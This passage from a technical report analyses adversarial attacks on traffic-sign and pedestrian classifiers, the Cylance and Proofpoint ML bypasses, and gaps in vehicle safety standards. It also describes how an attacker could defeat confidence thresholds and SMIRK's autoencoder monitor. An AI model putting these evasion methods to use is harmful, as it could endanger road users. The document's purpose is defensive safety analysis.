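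| 30 km/h | 30 cm | ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h | 30 cm | ConvNeXt | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h | 10 cm | ResNet-50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h | 10 cm | ConvNeXt | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the network misreads every frame, voting over several frames gives the same wrong answer. With the 10 cm display, the network recovers somewhere between 10 and 5 m from the sign. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers the last 5 m in less than 0.4 seconds, so the correct reading may come too late to be useful.

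The published confidences are for signs with the lights switched off. ResNet-50 averaged 97.9% on the stop sign and 99.95% on the speed limit sign, while ConvNeXt averaged only 71% and 67%. At those averages, at least a quarter of ConvNeXt's frames must have been below the 0.95 threshold, so the vehicle would often slow down without an attack. The experiment doesn't show how many of the misreadings would have passed the threshold.

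The attack works only if the camera's exposure is long enough to capture a full turn of the blade, which rules out bright daylight, and an infrared filter is an obvious defence. In night tests with car headlights, however, ResNet-50 misclassified every frame of both signs at all four distances.

### What production cars do

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested earlier hiding attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. These attacks try to stop a car from detecting a sign at all. A detector normally reports an object only if its score is high enough, so a hiding attack resembles an underconfidence attack. The result is more dangerous, however, because if the detector doesn't report a sign, there is no low-confidence classification to reject and nothing to make the vehicle slow down.

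The researchers designed the stickers using two public detectors as substitutes for the cars' own, then drove each car towards the altered signs at 5 mph, starting about 50 m away. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector, three times each. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. The other two involved the same car, which missed the stop sign in every run. One of these two attacks was the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method.

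The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when their attacks were transferred between research models. The 84 failures across the 28 combinations are good evidence that these particular attacks seldom transfer to production cars. Three runs are few for judging any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The cars show the driver the detected sign but not the classifier's confidence, so the tests can't measure how close the failed attacks came to succeeding.

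One likely reason for the failures is memory. Three of the four cars still remembered a sign that the researchers had shown for one second and then hidden for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past its position. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are $n$ such moments and they are independent. If the attack hides the sign with probability $h$ each time, or a fake sign passes with probability $f$ each time, then

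$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = h^n, \qquad P(\text{fake sign registers}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

Over ten independent moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of approaches, while a fake sign that passes 10% of the time succeeds in 65%. Real moments are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike. Still, when Wang and colleagues accounted for memory in their tests, some hiding attacks with apparent success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

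Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that missed the stop sign was one of the three that remember signs, and the car without this kind of memory was never fooled.

When the classifier misreads a sign, the effect depends on whether later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues left this case to future work, but Eykholt and colleagues' photographs provide an example. A vehicle using GTSRB-CNN that approached that stop sign head-on and kept the first confident reading would store a speed limit of 80 at 12 m. If later confident readings replaced earlier ones, the vehicle would still have a limit of 80, because GTSRB-CNN classified none of the head-on photographs as "stop". Requiring several confident readings before storing a sign would reduce the harm from an occasional confident error, but it would also make real signs easier to hide.

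Combining frames with other information can also help. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) put printed patches under traffic lights to make a red light look green. Their research car combined detections from two camera streams with earlier frames and a map of the traffic lights, and it was harder to fool than a single network. The car was only 1 to 7 m from the lights in these tests, so the results don't show how well the combination works at the distances where a faster car has to start braking.

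### A malware score that went from one extreme to the other

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product in use by customers, has a neural network that scores files from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign), according to SC Media. In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber found that the model was strongly biased towards files resembling a certain video game. They added text from the game to the end of malicious programs, without having to rewrite the malware. CPO Magazine reported that one file's score rose from −999 to 996 and another's from −975 to 984. Both final scores were too high for any practical threshold to flag the files as malicious.

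Reports of the bypass's success rate differ. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers report 100% for the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384. CPO Magazine gives 83% for the larger sample. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) cites about 85%, as well as Cylance's figure of 50% from internal tests. Even a 50% success rate would make the score a poor safeguard against someone who knew the bypass.

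Cylance disputed the description "universal bypass", and SecurityWeek reported that the company played down the impact. By 21 July, three days after the researchers published their findings, Cylance had sent customers an automatic update. The company said it had added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when some features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It considered the problem fully solved. But the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the remaining features to leave attackers enough freedom to bypass the classifier, because the weakness is common to machine-learning classifiers. It advised customers to add other layers of protection.

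### Exposed scores and a copied model

Proofpoint's commercial email filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it processed. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how researchers at Silent Break Security exploited these scores in 2019. They collected the scores and trained a substitute model to reproduce them, as in laboratory attacks, then studied the substitute to learn how to write malicious emails that the real filter would score favourably.

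INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for this flaw, rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, links to Proofpoint's notice about the flaw. A low rating for one email filter is weak evidence of the risk in a vehicle, where a favourable score for the wrong input can cause a collision.

Black-box searches can use reported confidence as a guide, so a car maker has a reason not to show it on the dashboard or make it readable through the diagnostic port. Hiding it is only a partial defence. The production car that missed the stop sign revealed no confidence, but the attackers did not need it because they had prepared the stickers on public detectors.

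### An attack that other components caught

MITRE's catalogue also includes a real attack on a commercial phishing detector, which calculated a "phishing score" from several image classifiers and used it to block or allow each page. In December 2022, a security company's logs showed that criminals had altered brand logos on fake login pages, apparently by hand, to evade the detector. The altered logos got past the classifier that detects imitations of known brands, but other parts of the system still flagged the pages.

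This case supports CERT's advice about extra layers. Changing a logo did not affect all of the phishing detector's components, because the others checked different features, such as the forms in which visitors type their passwords. For a vehicle, a map of speed limits or a second type of sensor would be closer to this kind of protection than a confidence threshold, which is not independent of the classifier's answer.

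### How often attackers try

The first 41 case studies in the July 2026 version of MITRE's catalogue consist of 30 exercises by researchers and 11 incidents. The phishing case is the only incident whose summary mentions a score. Two other incidents were frauds against identity checks that used face recognition, one worth $77 million and the other at least $3.4 million, so people do attack classifiers for money. Only one incident dates from 2025, and it involved malware hidden in model files. None dates from 2026.

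None of the 41 is a road accident, and neither the studies of signs nor the reports on security products trace any accident to manipulated confidence.

These counts can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many attacks people attempted or how many systems they could have attacked. Researchers have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that fails, so the 28 failures Wang and colleagues reported are unusual. Criminals and affected companies often have reasons to stay silent. The catalogue's details also need checking, since it dates the Cylance bypass to 7 September 2019, seven weeks after the publication date given by the CERT Coordination Center.

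The lack of known accidents is only weak reassurance, because investigators would find it hard to recognise manipulated confidence after a crash. They would need the camera images and the confidences from the seconds before it. They might find stickers on the sign, but an attacker could switch off an infrared display remotely and remove it later. An analyst can use the physical tests to estimate P for a vehicle that encounters an altered sign, but has to state the frequency of such signs as an assumption. The operator can start to check that assumption if the vehicle stores the image and confidence for every sign it acts on.

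## What safety standards and published safety cases say about relying on confidence

Safety standards offer little guidance to an analyst who has to assume how often signs are altered. The main standards for road vehicles divide hazards by cause and leave deliberate manipulation to a separate security analysis. A confidence threshold appears in the safety analysis, but whether it withstands an attack is left to the security analysis. Engineers can therefore credit the threshold with reducing risk even if nobody has tested it against an attack.

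### How ISO 21448 treats deliberate manipulation

ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken chip or a programming error. A misread sign usually involves no fault, because the network runs exactly as its developers built it and still gives the wrong answer. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind. It applies to systems that use sensors and complex algorithms to interpret their surroundings, which would include the vehicle's sign classifier.

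The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The version it replaced (ISO, 2019) already classed intentional alteration of a system's operation as feature abuse. The 2022 edition is due for revision.

Whether ISO 21448 covers a classifier's mistake can depend on whether an attacker caused it. Suppose passers-by put stickers on a stop sign at random, and a vehicle's classifier confidently misreads the sign. The standard covers that mistake, but would not cover it if an attacker had calculated the same pattern to fool the classifier, even though the camera would record the same image.

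The exclusion matters because of how engineers use the standard. They test the hazardous situations they know about, then look for unknown ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the last step as estimating how likely the vehicle is to meet an unknown hazardous situation. The developer accepts the remaining risk if it is small enough. That is reasonable for a sticker pattern that would almost never occur by chance. But an attacker can find the pattern on a computer and put it on any sign, so the estimate does not hold for the second stop sign.

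### The AI standard and the cybersecurity standard

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and comes closer to addressing confidence than either of them. It covers AI used as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the main function, and it has sections on managing uncertainty and designing thresholds.

However, it leaves the hazard analysis to the older standards. ISO defines its scope as risks from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and does not mention attacks. None of the five publications in its table of related documents is a cybersecurity standard. An engineer who uses it to justify the 0.95 threshold may therefore start from a hazard analysis that omits attacks.

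The corresponding standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles is ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021. In its central method, threat analysis, engineers list what is worth protecting in the vehicle's electronics, describe how an attacker could harm it, and rate the damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy. They also rate how feasible each attack is, for example from the time, expertise, equipment and access it requires. The feasibility rating is a class such as "low" or "high", not a frequency. An analyst who calculates risk as probability times severity (P × S) can therefore use the analysis to check S, but not to obtain P.

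UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the whole product is acceptably safe. It also requires a security plan but leaves most of the plan's content to other documents.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, covers deliberate manipulation, but it is not a standard that a product can pass or fail. Vassilev and colleagues intend it to give other standards and practice guides a common language. According to SecurityWeek, NIST warned when it published an earlier edition that no foolproof method existed for protecting AI systems. The taxonomy can help an analyst describe an attacker, but it does not set the conditions under which a confidence threshold is good enough.

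### What can fall between safety and security

In principle, the safety analysts refer deliberate attacks to the security analysts, who assess them and send back requirements. The table shows where a confident misreading would be handled, depending on its cause.

| Cause of the confident misreading | Analysis that covers it |
|---|---|
| Hardware fault or programming error | ISO 26262 |
| Fog, faded paint or random stickers | ISO 21448 |
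| Tampering with the image inside the vehicle | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | ISO/SAE 21434, if the threat analysis goes back as far as the training data |
| Stickers designed to fool the classifier | ISO/SAE 21434, if the engineers think of the sign as a way to attack the vehicle |
| A supplier who deliberately inflates confidence | None clearly |

Stickers designed to fool the classifier are easy to overlook because an attacker can put them on a road sign without access to the vehicle's electronics. The camera works properly and its data reach the classifier unaltered. A threat analysis that starts with who could access the electronics may therefore miss the stickers.

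Underconfidence attacks can also escape notice because security analysts may see no wrong answer, while safety analysts see a fallback that works as designed.

Both teams may also rely on the same confidence threshold without testing it against an attack that maximises confidence. The safety team measures the threshold on ordinary images and credits it with stopping nine out of ten misreadings. The security team finds this figure in the safety documents and rates a sticker attack as less harmful, because the vehicle will probably slow down. Each team can reasonably believe that the other has checked the threshold.

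### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act covers both errors and attacks. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes non-adversarial from adversarial causes, either of which can affect the model, its inputs or its training data.

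Article 15 does not mention confidence or calibration. Paragraph 5 probably still covers calibration attacks, because it refers to attempts to alter a system's outputs, and confidence is one of those outputs. Its narrower reference to inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake" might not cover them, since they don't change the answer. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers a dishonest lender who trains its own model to fake uncertainty, because the wording refers to unauthorised third parties and the lender owns the model.

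Paragraph 4 lists fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, and a confidence threshold with a fallback fits that description. Paragraph 5 calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. A threshold could count as a detection measure, but the supplier would need evidence that it still works during an attack, which test results on ordinary images would not provide.

These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. In general, a system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly.

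Even in 2028, Article 15 will not apply directly to the vehicle. The laws on vehicle approval are items 18 and 19 in Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, and most of the amended Act's requirements, including Article 15, do not apply to Section B products. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on vehicle safety. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to Section B, and new rules for AI in machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

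The law on medical devices, however, is in Section A, so Article 15 will apply directly to the diagnostic program that hands over to a doctor if the program is a safety component or a device in its own right and needs a third-party assessment. The Commission may limit particular requirements where the medical device law already gives equal protection.

### SMIRK: a published safety case

Standards leave developers to collect the evidence, so a finished safety case shows more clearly what relying on confidence involves. Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car.

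1. A radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image and reports one if its confidence is at least 0.448.
3. An autoencoder, a second network, checks whether the image resembles the training data. It compresses the image, reconstructs it, and rejects it if the mean squared difference between the two exceeds 0.004.
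4. A set of rules rejects physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
5. If every check agrees, the car brakes with full force.

Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448 and therefore left attacks out of the safety case. They also gave security a low priority among SMIRK's qualities. Their evidence covers only ordinary inputs, and even on those the confidence threshold let through more false detections than intended. They set the threshold at 0.448 using 27,843 validation images, so that false detections would equal 0.1% of the number of images. On two new sets of images from the same simulator, the rates were 0.42% and 0.21%. Many of the false detections were of cones and pyramids, which the network had not seen in training.

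The autoencoder brought the rate below the limit but also rejected real pedestrians. The table gives the results from the second set, which independent engineers used for verification.

| Measure | Limit | Confidence threshold alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |

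One of Borg and colleagues' tables prints 2,972 misses within 50 m, but the number of lost detections fits 2,927.

The average was 3.2%, but the rate differed widely between pedestrians. The verification images showed three figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The autoencoder wrongly rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of these showed the construction worker. Each figure went through the same 616 scenarios, so about 30,700 of the images at that distance should show the worker. The autoencoder therefore rejected about 8% of them, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker. Someone who wanted to stop SMIRK from braking would look for this kind of weakness.

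### What an attacker could do to SMIRK

Borg and colleagues tested the autoencoder on spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, and it rejected them all, but nobody had designed these shapes to deceive it. If an attacker changes every pixel value by 8/255 and the autoencoder fails to reproduce the change, this would typically add at most about 0.001 to the squared difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a quarter of the rejection threshold, so many attacked images would probably pass.

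Causing a false rejection may be easier. If the autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar pattern with an error of 0.5 per pixel value, the pattern has to cover only 1.6% of the image to reach the threshold of 0.004 by itself. In SMIRK's camera image, that is a square about 76 pixels wide. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show, so an attacker who gets the timing right might need to disturb only one image to prevent braking altogether.

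This is worse because SMIRK brakes only if all its checks agree. An attacker can prevent braking by fooling any one check, but has to fool all of them to cause unnecessary braking. If an attacker could fool each of three checks 30% of the time, independently, attempts to prevent braking would work 66% of the time and attempts to cause unnecessary braking 2.7% of the time.

Borg and colleagues accepted this imbalance in SMIRK because the driver can brake for a missed pedestrian but has almost no chance to counteract unnecessary braking, which can also be fatal. They accepted it even though they rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard. When a detection is uncertain, SMIRK therefore does nothing and leaves the decision to the driver. In a car without an attentive driver, rejecting a correct detection would leave the pedestrian with no protection.

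The full system braked in all 25 test scenarios with pedestrians, although two still ended in a collision. It never braked for the shapes in the other 13 scenarios. It also passed versions of these scenarios with random changes of up to 10%, but random changes are a poor test of how the system would handle an attacker, who searches for the worst case. Borg and colleagues plan to add search methods, which could find weaknesses that their systematic tests missed.

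### Should one analysis cover both accidents and attacks?

There are good arguments for leaving attackers out of a safety case such as SMIRK's. Safety engineers work with frequencies, and an attacker's decisions don't have a stable frequency. New attacks keep appearing, so security analysts must repeat their work more often than safety analysts normally revise a hazard analysis. Security analysts may also need to keep a weakness secret until a fix is ready, whereas a safety case is more convincing when outsiders can read it. Finally, nobody could finish a safety case that had to withstand every conceivable attacker.

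The opposing argument is that a safety claim has to hold whatever causes the failure. SMIRK's top requirement is that the car must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It makes no exception for attacks, and the pedestrian's injuries are the same whether or not an attack caused the collision. Anyone who reads that a threshold stops nine out of ten misreadings will assume that this is true on real roads, where attackers can put up stickers. The EU also does not require separate analyses. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act counts attacks by third parties among the risks specific to AI, and notes that manufacturers may assess such risks within their existing risk management.

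The first argument is persuasive about who should do the work, and the second about what the safety case has to claim. Security specialists can run the attacks, but the safety analyst needs a result that fits into the hazard analysis. The most useful result is the rate at which a specified attacker can make the classifier misread a sign with confidence above the threshold. A feasibility rating of "low" does not provide that rate. Without it, the safety case should limit its claim to unaltered signs and should not count the threshold as protection against misreading altered ones.

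### Conditions for crediting the threshold in the vehicle

The vehicle's designer wants to claim that the 0.95 threshold reduces the risk of a misread sign. For signs that an attacker may have altered, the safety case needs evidence on five points.

1. The safety case has to specify the attacker and the perturbation budget. For example, the attacker might be an outsider who can buy the same vehicle, show it any number of signs, and cover up to a tenth of a real sign with printed stickers. If the safety case assumes that this person can't alter the camera data, the security analysis has to support that assumption.

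2. The engineers have to test the threshold with attacks designed to defeat it. They need one attack that maximises the confidence of wrong answers and another that lowers the confidence of right ones, and they should report how often each crosses 0.95. If an attack fails on all of 300 independently chosen signs, its true success rate on such signs is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. A better attack might still succeed. A certificate would be stronger evidence, but only if its budget covers the stickers.

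3. The supplier has to document the origin of the model and its data, and show that the vehicle runs the version that the engineers tested, because the attacks in the second condition would not reveal a backdoor.

4. The fallback has to be safe even if the vehicle uses it at every sign. Borg and colleagues' rating of unnecessary braking is a warning here, because a vehicle that slows down sharply on a motorway creates a similar hazard. The engineers can force a rejection at every sign in a simulator and on a test track, with other traffic close behind. If the results are bad, the vehicle could slow down more gently or keep to the last confirmed limit while it asks a human to take over.

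5. The check has to be independent enough of the classifier that one alteration to the sign is unlikely to defeat both.

The threshold can meet the first four conditions with enough work. It fails the fifth by design.

### Why a classifier's confidence cannot check its answer independently

Reliability engineers use a simple model for safeguards that can fail together. Let $p$ be the share of signs that the classifier misreads, and β the share of those misreadings whose cause also defeats the safeguard. Of the remaining misreadings, the safeguard lets through a share $m$. The vehicle then acts on a misreading at a share of signs equal to

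$$p\,\bigl[\beta+(1-\beta)\,m\bigr]$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $m = 0.1$, a fully independent safeguard (β = 0) reduces accepted misreadings from 2% of signs to 0.2%. If β is 0.05, the share is 0.29%. If β is 1, the safeguard has no effect and the share stays at 2%.

For a confidence-maximising attack on a standard model, β is close to 1, because the attacker gets past the threshold by further increasing the same logit that caused the misclassification.

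The hazard analysis therefore needs separate entries for ordinary and altered signs. The entry for altered signs should assume that the threshold does not change P unless tests against the specified attacker show that it does.

A separate monitor that processes the same image, such as SMIRK's autoencoder, is only slightly more independent. It may react to different features, but it depends on the same camera, and an attacker who knows about it can search for an input that fools both it and the classifier. The engineers have to measure β by attacking the classifier and the monitor together, rather than assume a value.

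### What a second sensor or a plausibility check adds

SMIRK brakes only when it has evidence from both its radar and its camera. To make the car brake unnecessarily, an attacker therefore has to put a real object in its path as well as deceive the camera. A picture of a pedestrian on a roadside billboard would not be enough. The radar does not help against an attacker who wants to prevent braking, because SMIRK doesn't brake on radar evidence alone.

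Radar can't read a speed limit sign, so the vehicle needs another source, such as a map, to check the camera's reading. A cautious rule would let the vehicle lower its speed limit based on the camera alone, but raise it only if the map shows the same limit. If an attacker makes a 20 sign look like 70 and the map shows 20, the vehicle stays at 20. The attacker can still make a 70 sign look like 20, so the rule reduces the danger of speeding but not of needless slowing.

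The map can also fail to help where it is out of date. At roadworks, it may still list a limit of 70 when a temporary sign shows 20. If an attacker makes that sign look like 70, the misreading matches the map and the vehicle drives past the workers at 70. If the map were out of date for 1% of signs, it would fail to help with only about one in a hundred misreadings at randomly chosen signs, but an attacker can target the roadworks, where it would give no protection.

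A simple plausibility rule, such as not raising speed where the vehicle detects traffic cones or road workers, could cover part of this gap. The rule still depends on the camera, but an attacker would have to hide a whole scene instead of altering one sign. A live feed of roadworks from the road authority would be more independent. An attacker would have to break into a computer system or block the feed's signal, and a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 is much more likely to include those attacks than a sticker.
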